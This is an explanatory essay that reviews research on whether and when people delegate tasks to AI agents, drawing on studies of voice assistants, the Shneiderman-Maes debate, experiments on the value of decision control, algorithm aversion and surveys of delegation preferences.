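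Some evidence suggests that people benefit from doing their own thinking when they use an assistant. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) examined how people talked to an AI assistant about the board games Connect Four and Othello. Those who explained more of their own reasoning tended to play better without the assistant, and their measured skill beforehand did not explain the link. But people chose how to talk to the assistant, so other differences between them could explain it. The assistant's role also varied with the user, as it replied like a tutor when people explained their thoughts and gave a direct answer when they asked for a solution.

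Participants in *LLM-based In-situ Thought Exchanges for Critical Paper Reading* (2025) reported that discussing research papers with AI agents improved their critical thinking without noticeably increasing their workload. That is encouraging for Ruth, but these studies involved games and reading, so they don't show that she would choose a better holiday.

### The assistants that came before

Karl's expectation is older than today's agents. Luger and Sellen (2016), in *Like Having a Really bad PA*, interviewed 14 regular users of voice assistants between November 2014 and February 2015. Ten used Apple's Siri, five used Google Now and one used Microsoft's Cortana; two people used more than one. The title comes from a magazine editor who compared Siri to a bad personal assistant.

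People began by speaking in natural sentences, such as asking whether to take an umbrella, and then cut their requests down to keywords until the requests worked. One user found that Siri could report today's weather but offered a web search in reply to "what about tomorrow". After a few failures, people usually gave up on a task and used the assistant only for alarms, reminders and the weather. They did not trust it with calls or messages that could embarrass them, and even the two most committed users would not let it send a message until they had checked the text on the screen.

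Luger and Sellen found that people with less technical knowledge relied more on human conversation as a model, expected more and were more frustrated. Siri's built-in jokes drew people in but also suggested an intelligence it did not have. Google Now's users treated it as a search tool and had more accurate expectations. With so few interviews, it is hard to tell how much of this difference came from the products and how much from the people who chose them.

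Later research found similar limits. *What Makes a Good Conversation?* (2019) still described speech with such assistants as constrained and task-oriented. In *Investigating the effect of Mental Models in User Interaction* (2024), people who expected personalised answers or a conversation over several turns had less success than others with a system that answered only frequently asked questions. These expectations did harm because the system could not meet them, and they could help with a system that did. Some of the newcomers in the study by Shome and colleagues made the opposite mistake, expecting too little of the agent until they saw it work.

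### Whether the human comparison helps or misleads

Critics object that comparing an agent to a human aide implies abilities the agent does not have. A new aide learns the job, remembers corrections and usually notices when they are stuck. The developers in *From Correctness to Collaboration* valued the breadth of agents' knowledge but found that agents did not learn on the job as even a junior colleague would. Small warnings may not correct the impression. *Beyond Anthropomorphism* (2026) points out that Claude's interface shows the reminder that the AI can make mistakes in the smallest type on the page.

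The comparison can also confuse people about who is responsible for mistakes. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that companies could escape blame by attributing failures to their "agent". *Towards AI as Colleagues* (2025), though sympathetic to the idea of AI colleagues, warns that responsibility could become so spread out that no one is fully accountable. Users can also get the blame. According to *Imposing AI* (2025), the image of a dedicated assistant implies that it will do good work if briefed correctly, so a bad result looks like the fault of whoever wrote the brief. Some of the less technical people Luger and Sellen interviewed blamed themselves when a voice assistant failed, and one said it made him feel stupid.

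Defenders can reply that people need a way to predict what an unfamiliar system will do, and they already know how to deal with other people. *Beyond Anthropomorphism* traces this argument to the philosopher Daniel Dennett. We predict that a bird will fly off because it "knows" the cat is coming and is "afraid", and the prediction works whatever goes on inside the bird. Similarly, someone who imagines briefing a capable stranger will think to mention the budget, the dates and the reason for the trip. Few people could write such a brief from a technical description of the model.

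People can also want an AI to be like a colleague in some ways but not others. The professionals in the study by Petridis and colleagues wanted an AI with a colleague's judgement, one that would challenge a flawed plan and ask what they really wanted. They did not want to motivate it, thank it or worry about badgering it. Their ideal AI would be a partner to think with while the plan was unsettled and a capable assistant once it was clear.

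The reply is more convincing about instructions than about responsibility. Whether the company calls the agent a tool or a teammate, Karl can try briefing it as he would a person, then add whatever he finds was missing. But trial and error won't make the agent answerable for a lost deposit. If a human aide booked a non-refundable flat against his wishes, Karl could ask for an explanation and expect the aide to put things right. An agent may apologise, but Karl or a company still has to bear the loss. Ruth has less to worry about because she makes the booking herself.

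## People who would rather not delegate at all

Omar books his own holidays because he likes choosing where to stay. Other people who would turn an agent down have different reasons. Some expect it to make mistakes, or think explaining what they want would take longer than booking it themselves. Others don't want software to have their card number, or feel they would have to answer for whatever it did. A better agent would persuade some of these people but not others.

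### The 1997 debate

Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland and Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory set out most of these reasons, and the replies to them, in debates at two conferences in early 1997. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts.

Shneiderman defended direct manipulation, a term he had coined in 1982 for interfaces in which people point at things on a screen, see the effect within a tenth of a second and can reverse it. One of his examples was a plot of the records of 4,700 young offenders by age and days until a decision on their treatment. His team suspected a bug when strange lines appeared, but the lines turned out to be drug arrests that one county had made on a single day. Shneiderman doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate every pattern a person might notice at a glance.

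His main concern was responsibility. He thought that people take responsibility for what they do with software when they can predict and control it, and that talk of "intelligent" agents undermines this. He also believed that "users want to have the feeling they did the job".

Maes wanted software that learns a person's habits, takes the initiative and keeps working while the person does something else. She argued that the web was too large and changeable to lay out on a screen, that most new users had no training, and that people with too much to do have to delegate. Her group had built a marketplace called Kasbah, where agents bought and sold second-hand goods. A user could tell an agent to ask $12 for a CD, accept no less than $9, and lower the price only towards the end of two months. Maes said some tasks were not worth doing oneself, however good the tools. For example, she would not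 repair her own car even if it had a perfect interface for fixing the engine.

Maes and Shneiderman disagreed less than the title of their debate suggests. Maes said that agents complement direct manipulation and that users must be able to bypass them. Shneiderman conceded "half a point", accepting that software could adapt out of sight, as a car engine does, provided the driver always knew what pressing the pedal would do. Maes also said that they had different users in mind, since Shneiderman designed for professionals with well-organised data and she designed for untrained people on the web.

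Maes deliberately chose tasks in which a mistake, such as suggesting a dull web page, does little harm. Agents that pay deposits and send emails can do more harm when they make mistakes, so her case for delegation applies less well to them.

### Mistakes and explanations

Some people don't delegate because they think agents make too many mistakes. Agents are improving quickly, so this reason may not last. A fair comparison would also count the mistakes people make when they do the task themselves, such as booking the wrong dates.

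However, a low error rate may not be enough. Shneiderman noted that operators in cockpits and nuclear control rooms tend to switch off an automatic system in an emergency if they are unsure what it will do, even when it could have helped. A traveller might similarly prefer their own mistakes, which they know how to look for, to an agent's rarer but stranger ones. This traveller would delegate only if the agent's errors became predictable or too rare to worry about.

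The time needed to explain a task matters most when the task is short or happens only once. Suppose, hypothetically, that a weekly grocery order takes 10 minutes by hand. Explaining the household's habits to an agent takes 15 minutes, and each order then needs a one-minute instruction. The first order takes 6 minutes longer with the agent than by hand, so delegating would waste time if the household placed only one. After the second order, the agent has saved 3 minutes overall.

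Maes answered that an agent can learn by watching its user. One of her group's programs, Letizia, picked out common keywords from the pages a person visited and looked ahead for links that might interest them. As agents of this kind improve, they need less explanation, so this objection should also weaken.

It will not disappear for people who, like Ruth, find out what they want only by looking. An agent could show them photos and ask, but then they would still be looking through flats, which is the work they were supposed to hand over.

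### Money and responsibility

A more capable agent does less to reassure people who worry about giving it access to their accounts. An agent that never misreads a date might still pay a fraudulent website, or a criminal might take over the account it uses. *US consumers embrace AI agents but fear money risk* (Bacudo, 2026) reports a survey of 2,026 US adults by SEON, which sells fraud prevention and so has a commercial interest in the subject. Half of the respondents said they were uncomfortable with an agent using their credit card details, even to complete a purchase they had requested. Only 15% would share financial information with an agent, while 38% would share their location.

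The usual reply is to limit what the agent can reach. A traveller could give it a prepaid card with 1,200 euros on it instead of access to their savings. Half of SEON's respondents said that human support when something went wrong would increase their trust, and 42% chose the ability to reverse mistakes. Companies and banks could offer both without any improvement in the agent, so how long this objection lasts depends on them as well as on AI developers.

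People who feel responsible for the result worry instead that others will blame them for the agent's mistakes. If the family arrives to find the flat booked for the following week, they will hold Omar responsible, even if the agent made the booking.

Shneiderman told a story about this after the second debate, in which Maes had suggested that his autofocus camera was a sort of agent. Alan Wexelblat had used the camera to photograph the event, and almost every picture was blurred because the camera focused on whatever was in the centre of the frame, usually the poster behind the speakers. Shneiderman blamed himself for not explaining this, and thought Wexelblat might share the blame for taking the pictures and the manufacturer for a design that gave no warning.

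Maes agreed that people should take responsibility for their agents but did not see why responsibility was a problem specific to agents rather than software in general. Managers also delegate work that they remain responsible for. On this view, responsibility is a reason to choose an agent carefully and check its work, not a reason to refuse one.

Many people don't accept that the responsibility is theirs. SEON asked who should take responsibility when an agent completes a fraudulent transaction. Among those with an opinion, 65% named the company behind the agent, 14% themselves, 11% the merchant and 10% the bank or card provider. The party people think should be responsible may not be the one that ends up paying.

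A law or a contract could make the company bear the loss, but a teacher would still have to explain a wrong grade to the student, and Omar would still have to tell his family why they had nowhere to sleep. With a better agent, people would have to explain such mistakes less often, but the job would still fall to whoever delegated the task.

### Keeping a decision from anyone

Omar's own reason for not handing over the choice would apply even to a perfect agent. Maes has the opposite preference about her car, which she would not repair herself even with perfect tools. Her argument does not imply that Omar should delegate. She also admitted that people who delegate a task do not learn to do it. She could accept never learning about cars, as long as a mechanic was always available, because she preferred to learn other things. Someone who wants to get to know a region by planning a trip there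 might reasonably decide not to delegate the planning.

Omar might also refuse to let his sister choose the flat, in which case his reluctance has little to do with AI. Economists have measured this general reluctance to delegate by testing how much money people will give up to make a decision themselves.

In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) had pairs of people play a game about a risky project. One player, the owner, could run the project or hand it over to the other, the deputy. Whoever ran it chose between two versions, one usually better for the owner and the other for the deputy. That person also chose an effort level from 0 to 100, which set the percentage chance of success and cost them money. The owner had to name the minimum effort they would require from the deputy before handing the project over.

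The payoffs in one round show how this reveals the value of control. An owner who cared only about average earnings would choose an effort of 60, worth 136 points after costs. A deputy's effort of 40 would also be worth 136 points to the owner, because the deputy would bear the cost of the effort. This owner should therefore delegate at any effort of 40 or more. Another owner might insist on at least 60, at which delegating is worth 154 points. That owner treats 136 points with control as equal to 154 without it, so control is worth 18 points to them.

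Real owners might also demand more effort because they dislike risk. To allow for this, the researchers turned each owner's choices into two lotteries, one for keeping control and one for handing it over. They later asked the owner how much each lottery was worth, without saying where it came from. If owners placed no value on control itself, they should have valued both equally. In the working paper, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2013) report that owners valued the delegation lotteries 16.7% more on average. The main sessions had 104 participants, mostly students in Zurich.

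Owners valued control more when the deputy's interests were closer to their own, so distrust of the deputy's motives does not explain the result. They also valued control more when the stakes doubled. In *The intrinsic value of decision rights*, Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter (2023) later closely replicated the results for individuals and found no overall difference between individuals and teams.

In *The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2014), participants could bet on themselves or on a partner to answer a quiz question correctly. The researchers also asked them how likely each was to succeed, to distinguish a wish for control from overconfidence. To earn the most by their own estimates, participants should have bet on themselves 56.4% of the time, but they did so 64.9% of the time. The average participant gave up 8% to 15% of expected earnings to keep control.

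This premium was small in absolute terms and varied among participants. In the working paper of the same name, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2012) put it at $0.62 to $1.19 on a bet that paid $20 if it succeeded. Of the 69 participants whose choices followed a consistent rule, only 18 clearly gave up expected earnings to keep control, six gave them up to avoid control, and the other 45 did not clearly do either.

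The premium mattered most when the two chances were within 10 percentage points of each other. In those cases, participants bet on themselves 65.8% of the time, compared with the 53.8% that their own estimates justified. When the chances differed by more than 20 points, people almost always took the better bet. A general wish for control might therefore matter less as agents outperform their users by wider margins. The overall gap was also smaller among participants who could see their own estimates as they chose. They bet on themselves 59.9% of the time, compared with the 56.3% that their estimates justified.

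Participants in the two experiments paid to keep the decision even though they were only picking numbers and placing bets, which offered nothing like the pleasure of choosing a holiday. Omar also enjoys the browsing, so he may be willing to give up more. Owens and colleagues point out that people who lose money through overconfidence are plainly worse off, but that this is less clear for people who give up money because they value control.

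### Keeping a decision from a machine

People might object to handing a decision to software even if they would hand it to another person. *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux, 2020) reports a repeat of the project game in France and Japan, in which some participants had a computer program as their deputy. The researchers told participants that the program always chose the version that was better for the deputy and set its effort at random. They analysed the choices of 274 owners.

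| Average value of control, in points | Human deputy | Program as deputy |
|---|---|---|
| France | 41 | 37 |
| Japan | 19 | 41 |

People valued control even when no other person could take it from them. Ferreira and colleagues tested three possible motives: independence from other people, power over them, and self-reliance (the wish to carry out one's own decision). Only self-reliance had a clear positive effect. In France, participants valued control at about 90 cents when they faced the program, slightly less than when they faced a person.

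The Japanese participants valued control about twice as much against the program, which might reflect an extra reluctance to delegate to machines. But the program chose its effort at random, so the experiment provides little evidence about how people would treat a capable agent.

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people often choose a human forecaster over a statistical algorithm that predicts more accurately. Participants decided whether their pay should depend on the future forecasts of the algorithm or of a human. Those who had seen the algorithm perform were less confident in it and less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human. Dietvorst and colleagues attribute this to people losing confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake.

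In a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) ran three studies in which participants chose between their own forecasts and those of an algorithm built by experts. People were willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly, which suggests that this aversion was not absolute.

*Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* connects this result with the experiments on control. People who want to be the author of an outcome may refuse to delegate a decision to another person, and may also refuse to use an algorithm unless they can adjust its predictions slightly. An apparent dislike of machines may partly be the same wish for control that people show towards other people.

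Later research has also challenged the idea that people distrust algorithms in general. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reported that people prefer algorithmic to human judgment. Its review of earlier work suggests that this preference depends on the subject. People relied on friends more than on recommendation software for books, films and jokes, but in a study of logic problems they agreed more with the same argument when it came from a computer. Choosing a holiday rental involves both taste and calculation, so someone might trust an agent to compare prices but not to judge whether a flat is charming.

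Information about accuracy can also help. In one experiment in *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic* (2025), showing people how accurate human and algorithmic forecasts were could cancel the effect of feedback on their preferences. In other experiments in the series, the labels on the forecasts influenced which ones people chose.

People may also judge an algorithm's mistakes harshly because using an algorithm is unusual. *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors* (Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler, 2025) reports two studies, with 1,199 participants, on how much this harshness depends on what people regard as the conventional way to do a task. If convention explains much of the harshness, it should fade as agents become common, even if they still make as many mistakes.

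These findings don't transfer directly to AI agents. A forecasting algorithm produces a number and a person decides what to do with it, whereas an agent may act before the person has reviewed its choice, for example by paying a deposit. Many of the experiments also compare an algorithm with another person, while Omar's alternative to an agent is to do the job himself. Still, the experiments suggest that people's reluctance to use machines is less fixed than the term "algorithm aversion" implies.

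### How wide use and wide refusal can both be true

Recent surveys seem to contradict each other about how many people refuse agents. *Australians wary of personal AI agents, survey finds* (Laguilles, 2026) reports that only about a quarter of Australians surveyed would consider using a personal AI agent. The market research firm Conjointly surveyed 1,442 Australian adults in October 2026 and asked 1,385 US adults the same questions. In SEON's survey, about two-thirds of US adults said they used an agent every week.

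| Survey | Question, in paraphrase | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Conjointly, Australia | Would you consider using a personal AI agent? | 26% yes, 51% no, 23% unsure |
| Conjointly, Australia | Which of ten tasks would you let it do without checking with you first? | 50% none |
| Conjointly, US | Would you consider using a personal AI agent? | 32% yes |
| Conjointly, US | Which of the ten tasks would you let it do? | 40% none |
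| SEON, US | Do you use an AI agent at least once a week for a personal task? | 68% yes |
| SEON, US | How comfortable are you with an agent using your card for a purchase you requested? | 50% uncomfortable |

Differences between the two countries explain little of the gap, because only 32% of Conjointly's American respondents would consider a personal agent. The wording probably matters more. "A personal AI agent" sounds like a new product to adopt, while using "an AI agent" for "a personal task" could include asking a chatbot for recipes. Neither news report gives the definition of "agent" that respondents saw. The 68% is therefore weak evidence that most Americans let software act for them.

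A regular user can also be a refuser. If 68% of SEON's respondents use an agent every week and 50% are uncomfortable with it using their card, between 18% and 50% must belong to both groups. They may use an agent to compare flats and then pay for one themselves. *Consumers want AI to help them shop* (Sandle, 2026) reports a similar boundary in European research, in which consumers seemed comfortable with advice from AI but most were not ready to give an agent control of their money.

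Conjointly asked which tasks people would let an agent do without checking with them first, which is a stricter condition than delegation. Karl, who wants the final approval, could honestly refuse every task that ends in a commitment. His results would then look much like Omar's. Ines would probably tick several tasks.

Even so, the answers varied with the task. A quarter of Australians would let an agent add items to a shopping list unsupervised, and 19% would let it negotiate a lower bill. For managing a calendar and reserving a restaurant table, the share was 17% each. Only 8% would let it book flights or holidays, and 7% would let it make a purchase. Most people can undo a shopping list entry in seconds, so this pattern fits the worry about money and mistakes that are hard to reverse.

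People who reject agents in general may still accept one for particular tasks. Half of the Australians would let an agent do at least one of the ten tasks unsupervised, but only 26% would consider using an agent. At least 24% therefore accepted a task without saying they would consider using an agent. Some of these people were unsure, and others may have seen no point in adopting an agent for a small task such as keeping a shopping list.

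Age made a large difference in both surveys. In Australia, 38% of people under 30 would consider a personal agent, compared with 12% of those over 55. In SEON's survey, however, Millennials were the least likely to be uncomfortable about card use, at 34%, compared with 47% of the younger Gen Z and 65% of Boomers. Older people may have more money to lose, less experience with agents or more settled habits, but the surveys cannot separate these explanations.

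These figures also don't show how many people are like Omar. SEON asked what would increase people's trust in agents, and 23% said nothing would. Some of them may expect fraud no matter what safeguards are in place, while others may trust agents well enough but still want to book their own holidays.

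## Whether the expectation belongs to the person or to the task

Omar books his own holidays, but we can't tell from that whether he delegates his expense claims. If he thinks software should never act for him, he fills in the forms himself. But he may hand them over as gladly as Ines does if he only keeps the jobs he enjoys.

*Delegating or Doing?* (2026) concludes that use of an assistant depends more on who the user is than on what the task demands, whereas Wheeler and colleagues (2026) conclude that willingness to delegate depends heavily on the task.

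The two views predict different answers when the same people judge several tasks. Suppose Ines and Omar rate two tasks by how much of each an agent should do, from 0 (none) to 4 (all of it).

| Invented example | Ines, expense claim | Ines, holiday rental | Omar, expense claim | Omar, holiday rental |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the person matters | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the task matters | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
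| The combination matters | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

If only the person matters, we can predict Omar's answer about the holiday from his answer about the forms. If only the task matters, we can predict his answers from Ines's. If the combination of person and task matters, the two agree about the forms but disagree completely about the holiday, so neither prediction works.

Researchers often express the person's share as an intraclass correlation, the proportion of the variation in the answers that comes from differences between people. It is 1 in the top row of the table and 0 in the middle row. Values in between are harder to interpret. If each person judges each task only once, a real preference, such as Omar's for choosing the flat, looks the same as a careless answer.

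### The four-factor framework

Much of this research builds on a framework from before today's agents existed. Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, proposed that four factors affect whether people want to delegate a task to AI:

- Motivation is how much the person enjoys the task, values it or wants to master it.
- Difficulty covers the effort, expertise, creativity and social skills the task needs, and the person's confidence in doing it.
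- Risk covers how likely failure is, how much harm it would do and whether someone must answer for it.
- Trust covers whether the person thinks the AI can do the task, will protect their interests and can explain itself.

The framework allows for differences between people and between tasks. Two people can have different motivation for the same task, and one person can trust an AI to book flights but not to make a diagnosis.

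Lubars and Tan studied preferences for delegating 100 tasks to AI, from jury duty to reading bedtime stories. They collected ten responses for each task, 1,000 in total, from US workers on the online platform Mechanical Turk. Half of the responses were about doing the task oneself, and half were about asking someone qualified to do it. Respondents chose among four arrangements: no AI, a person leading with help from AI, AI leading and checking with the person, and AI alone. Four people could each choose a different arrangement for the same holiday rental.

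Most people wanted a person to lead, with help from AI, and no task had an average answer close to full automation. When people imagined doing the task themselves, their preference for automation correlated most strongly with their trust in the AI's ability (0.52) and in its regard for their interests (0.48). They wanted less automation for tasks that needed social skills (−0.30) or creativity (−0.22). The correlations with motivation were weak, and neither motivation nor risk correlated significantly with the preference for automation after correction for the number of tests.

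Motivation may still matter for particular tasks. On a scale from 1 (no AI) to 4 (AI alone), people rated reading bedtime stories 1.8 on average and scheduling an important business meeting 3. They considered the meeting riskier and trusted AI about equally with both, but they were much more motivated to read the stories themselves. Each average comes from only about five people, though.

People also disagreed widely about the same task. On a measure where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was only 0.06 when people imagined the task as their own and 0.17 when they imagined someone else doing it. Cleaning the house and breaking up with a partner were among the most contentious tasks. This suggests that the task alone doesn't determine whether people want to delegate it. But each respondent judged only one task, so Lubars and Tan could not tell whether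 someone who refused help with cleaning would refuse it with every task.

### Nine tasks for each person

Wheeler and colleagues wrote descriptions of 45 tasks an AI agent might do, five in each of nine areas of life. A computer picked one task from each area for each of the 289 US respondents. The study collected 2,601 answers between April and July 2026. The tasks were hypothetical, and respondents did not use an agent.

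| Area of life | Example of a task | Average automation wanted (0 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | Booking flights and hotels | 2.40 |
| Communication | Translating a conversation | 2.37 |
| Learning | Practising a language | 2.26 |
| Household | Finding recipes | 2.09 |
| Personal finance | Cancelling unused subscriptions | 2.07 |
| Work | Reviewing job applicants | 1.96 |
| Physical health | Keeping track of medication | 1.95 |
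| Creative work | Drafting a story or article | 1.93 |
| Mental health | Writing a journal | 1.51 |

The same people judged all nine areas, so differences between respondents cannot explain why these averages differ. Respondents wanted no automation at all in 31.8% of answers about mental health and 9.7% of those about learning.

Still, the area of life is a poor predictor of what a particular person will want. The published figures imply that differences between the nine averages account for only about 4% of the variation in the answers. The rest comes from differences between people, between tasks within an area, and between people's reactions to particular tasks, along with chance. In personal finance, for example, 18.7% of answers were for no automation and 17.0% were for complete automation. Wheeler and colleagues do not report how much of the variation lay between people, so their study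 cannot show how consistent each person was.

They also used a regression model to examine which factors were associated with wanting more automation, accounting for similarity among each person's nine answers. The main version covered 2,366 answers from 263 people and adjusted for the area of life and for characteristics such as age, income and experience with AI.

| Predictor | Difference in automation wanted (0 to 4) |
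|---|---|
| One point more trust in the agent for this task | +0.47 |
| One point more wish for AI to lead when working with a person | +0.20 |
| Having used AI for this task before | +0.16 |
| One point more expected financial savings | +0.07 |
| One point more worry about a less fulfilling life | −0.08 |

Suppose Karl trusts an agent two points more with flights than with his household budget, and has used AI only for flights. Other things being equal, the model would predict that he wants 1.1 points more automation for flights than for the budget. That is more than the difference between the averages for travel and mental health.

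The trust coefficient does not show whether the person or the task matters more. People may want more automation for the tasks they most trust an agent to do, or trusting people may want more automation of everything, and the model does not separate these effects. General attitude to AI had no clear association with how much automation people wanted (0.03, p = 0.47). This may be only weak evidence against the importance of the person, because someone who likes AI may also trust it with each task, and the trust coefficient would then already include much of the effect of attitude.

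These results confirm the importance of trust in Lubars and Tan's framework. They also give some support to motivation, since worry about fulfilment had a small but statistically clear association with automation. Risk again mattered less than one might expect. Concern about privacy was highest for mental health and personal finance, but it had almost no association with automation after adjustment (0.003). Whether the task affected the long-term well-being of respondents or people they cared about also made little difference.

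### Bounded autonomy

Respondents who wanted at least some automation also described in their own words how the agent should work. Of 2,156 usable answers, 66.2% described assistance (such as suggesting, explaining or working alongside the user), 48.0% described autonomous execution (the agent does the task itself), and 25.6% described both. These are percentages of answers, not people, since one person could give up to nine.

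The answers differed greatly by task. Assistance appeared in 91.9% of answers about support with emotional distress, while autonomous execution appeared in 76.8% of those about scheduling appointments. Ruth's idea of an agent therefore seems common for some tasks and Ines's for others.

Many answers combined the two in a bounded autonomy, where the agent does most of the work but the user keeps certain decisions or the final approval. One person wanted an agent to adjust their health routines "autonomously, but I want to approve and review major changes". Another wanted the agent to check for a leak and would then make sure themselves that everything looked right.

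It is less clear how common this preference is. Only 8.8% of the answers explicitly kept review, approval or the final decision for the user. Some people may have taken approval for granted and not mentioned it, so the true share could be higher. But the 25.6% of answers that described both assistance and execution are not a good estimate either, because someone can ask an agent to suggest a flat and then book it without wanting to approve the booking. If wanting assistance and wanting execution were unrelated, about 31.8% of the answers would have contained both.

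Wheeler and colleagues suggest asking separately how much of the work the agent does, how involved the user stays, who leads, and who has authority over important actions. In the survey, wanting more collaboration was barely associated with wanting less automation, so people do not seem to treat the two as opposites.

Bounded autonomy can also reconcile the two views. Karl may expect the agent to do the work on every task but ask before committing him to anything. The agent would then have nothing to ask about in a recipe search, but would need his approval before paying the deposit on a holiday booking. If a survey asks only how much of each task he wants automated, his answers will vary even though his expectation is the same throughout.

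The Virginia Tech students' reactions fit this rule, since they wished for a chance to approve the email far more than they did for their other tasks. Wheeler and colleagues did not measure authority on a scale, so their survey cannot show whether people apply such a rule consistently.

### What people do when they can choose each time

People may behave differently when they have a real choice between doing a task and delegating it. *Delegating or Doing?* reports an experiment with 73 undergraduates who managed posts and user accounts on a website. Of these, 23 had only the ordinary buttons and forms, 25 could also ask an AI assistant to make the changes, and 25 had the same options but were told to rely on the assistant as much as possible. Everyone did the same 16 tasks, such as editing a profile or deleting a post, in the same order.

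The 50 students who had the assistant sent it an average of 0.39 messages per task when deleting something, 0.39 when looking something up, 0.35 when creating something and 0.25 when updating something. The researchers had expected people to use the assistant less for riskier operations, but the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.086).

Telling students to rely on the assistant raised average use only modestly. Students differed much more from one another. The intraclass correlation was 0.50, so about half of the variation in assistant use was between students. Some used it for many tasks and others hardly at all, even in the group told to rely on it.

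This is the most direct support for the person view, but the tasks all involved records on one website, whereas Wheeler and colleagues' tasks ranged from booking flights to writing a journal. Tasks this similar cannot explain much of the variation, so the person's share of it will look larger. Deleting a record in an experiment also has few consequences for the student, unlike deleting the family's photos.

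The groups also did not differ significantly in speed, although the group told to rely on the assistant averaged 5.7 clicks and the group without it averaged 10.0. Students could therefore follow their habits without losing much time. Their preference for one route might weaken if the other saved an hour.

The number of messages is an imperfect measure of delegation too, because a student who gets a post deleted with one clear message has delegated as much as one who needs three. The researchers suggest that a general tendency to trust machines may explain the differences between students, but they did not measure trust. Students may also have settled into a habit after the first few tasks, which would look like a stable preference within one session.

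People can also change the role they want within a single task. In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (Nargund, Caetano and colleagues, 2025), 21 chess players shared each move with an AI partner. On every turn, a player could choose the type of piece and let the AI choose the move, or do the reverse.

The players changed roles on 405 of 1,167 moves, less often than if they had picked at random, but most did not treat their role as fixed. Some let the AI choose the piece when they had too many options or too little time. Others took over that choice to protect a valuable piece. One player began to restrict the AI's options after one of its early moves lost a knight.

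In this game, a player's role depended partly on the board position and on what the AI had just done. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' Wizard-of-Oz study likewise switched between reviewing the agent's work and controlling it. Still, chess players who must choose a role on every turn probably switch more readily than someone who has left an agent to book a flat. Players also had to delegate half of each move whatever their role, so they could neither refuse to delegate nor hand over the whole game.

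Records from agents in everyday use could show which tasks people delegate. Broader data on generative AI show this only in part. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) used a nationally representative survey to measure adoption for individual work tasks, but using AI for a task can mean asking it a question rather than delegating the work. Even with a complete count of delegated tasks, a million flight bookings could come from people who delegate everything or from people who delegate only flight bookings. To separate the person's influence from the task's, the data would also need to show which tasks came from the same user.

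### Differences between people and countries

A much larger survey suggests that some people are more willing than others to delegate in general. *Who lets AI take over?* (Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers from 30,994 internet users in 35 countries, collected in July and August 2023. The questions were about social roles rather than errands. Respondents said whether they would let an AI doctor diagnose them, let an AI teacher teach their child, or discuss a minor mental health problem with a chatbot. The fourth question, about an AI companion, came closest to an agent's work because it mentioned support with "day-to-day tasks".

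| Role | Average willingness across countries | Lowest and highest country |
|---|---|---|
| Companion | 75.7% | 50.8% and 89.2% |
| Mental health adviser | 60.6% | 33.0% and 85.9% |
| Teacher | 49.8% | 24.9% and 77.4% |
| Doctor | 45.3% | 25.6% and 71.3% |

The role clearly mattered, as acceptance differed by about 30 percentage points between companion and doctor. But people who accepted one role also tended to accept the others, and a statistical model with a single general willingness to delegate fitted the answers well. Trust in online information was the strongest predictor of this willingness. Estimated acceptance of an AI doctor rose from 30.4% among people with fairly low trust to 54.5% among those with fairly high trust. Women were less willing than men to accept AI in each of the four roles, by 14.5 points for the doctor and 4.3 for the companion.

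Willingness still differed by nearly 30 points between countries after the researchers adjusted for gender, trust, optimism, life satisfaction, loneliness and anxiety. It was high in Egypt, for example, and low in France. Yankouskaya and colleagues suggest that trust in institutions, shortages of doctors and teachers, and national attitudes to new technology may help explain the gap, but they did not test these explanations.

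Differences between people and between countries together accounted for 52% of the variation that remained after the model allowed for the role and the measured characteristics. Under the usual assumptions for this kind of model, the published figures imply that about 44 of those 52 percentage points came from differences between people in the same country and only 8 from differences between countries. Nationality is therefore a poor guide to what an individual wants, despite the large gaps between some national averages.

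The survey's wording may partly explain the general willingness. All four statements expressed acceptance of AI, so someone who tends to agree with any statement would seem willing to delegate every role. This tendency can also differ between countries.

The wording also affects comparisons between tasks. Mental health came second of four roles in this survey but last of nine areas in the one by Wheeler and colleagues. The category is too broad to have one level of acceptance, since talking through a minor problem with a chatbot requires much less of a person than letting an agent take over as much as possible of their journal or emotional support.

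### Whether the expectation lasts

The expectation depends on both the person and the task. The same people wanted less automation for mental health than for travel, and fewer would accept an AI doctor than an AI companion. *From Users to Delegators* (Ho, Wu and colleagues, 2024) also found, in preliminary results from over 300 people, that some influences on delegating writing to AI depended on the type of task. But the website experiment and the 35-country survey both found large differences between people that persisted across tasks or roles. A reasonable reading is that people have a general level of willingness, which rises or falls with how much they trust an agent with the particular task and how much they want to do it themselves.

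But an expectation that belongs to a person should also last. The website experiment took place in one session, and the surveys by Wheeler and colleagues and Yankouskaya and colleagues each recorded a person's answers once. These studies therefore show that a person's expectations are consistent across tasks, but not whether they last.

A small study suggests that people's plans to delegate can change quickly. In *I'm not thinking anymore, just following the path* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025), 16 creators of digital comics used ChatGPT 3.5 and Midjourney to develop a story, design a character and draw it. After each step, they said how much they would delegate in future. In 28 of the 48 cases, their plan differed from what they had just done, and in 23 of those they planned to delegate less. They often complained that they had stopped thinking for themselves or that the results were unoriginal.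 The tools were old, and the creators may have delegated more in the study than they would at home, so this is weak evidence about settled expectations.

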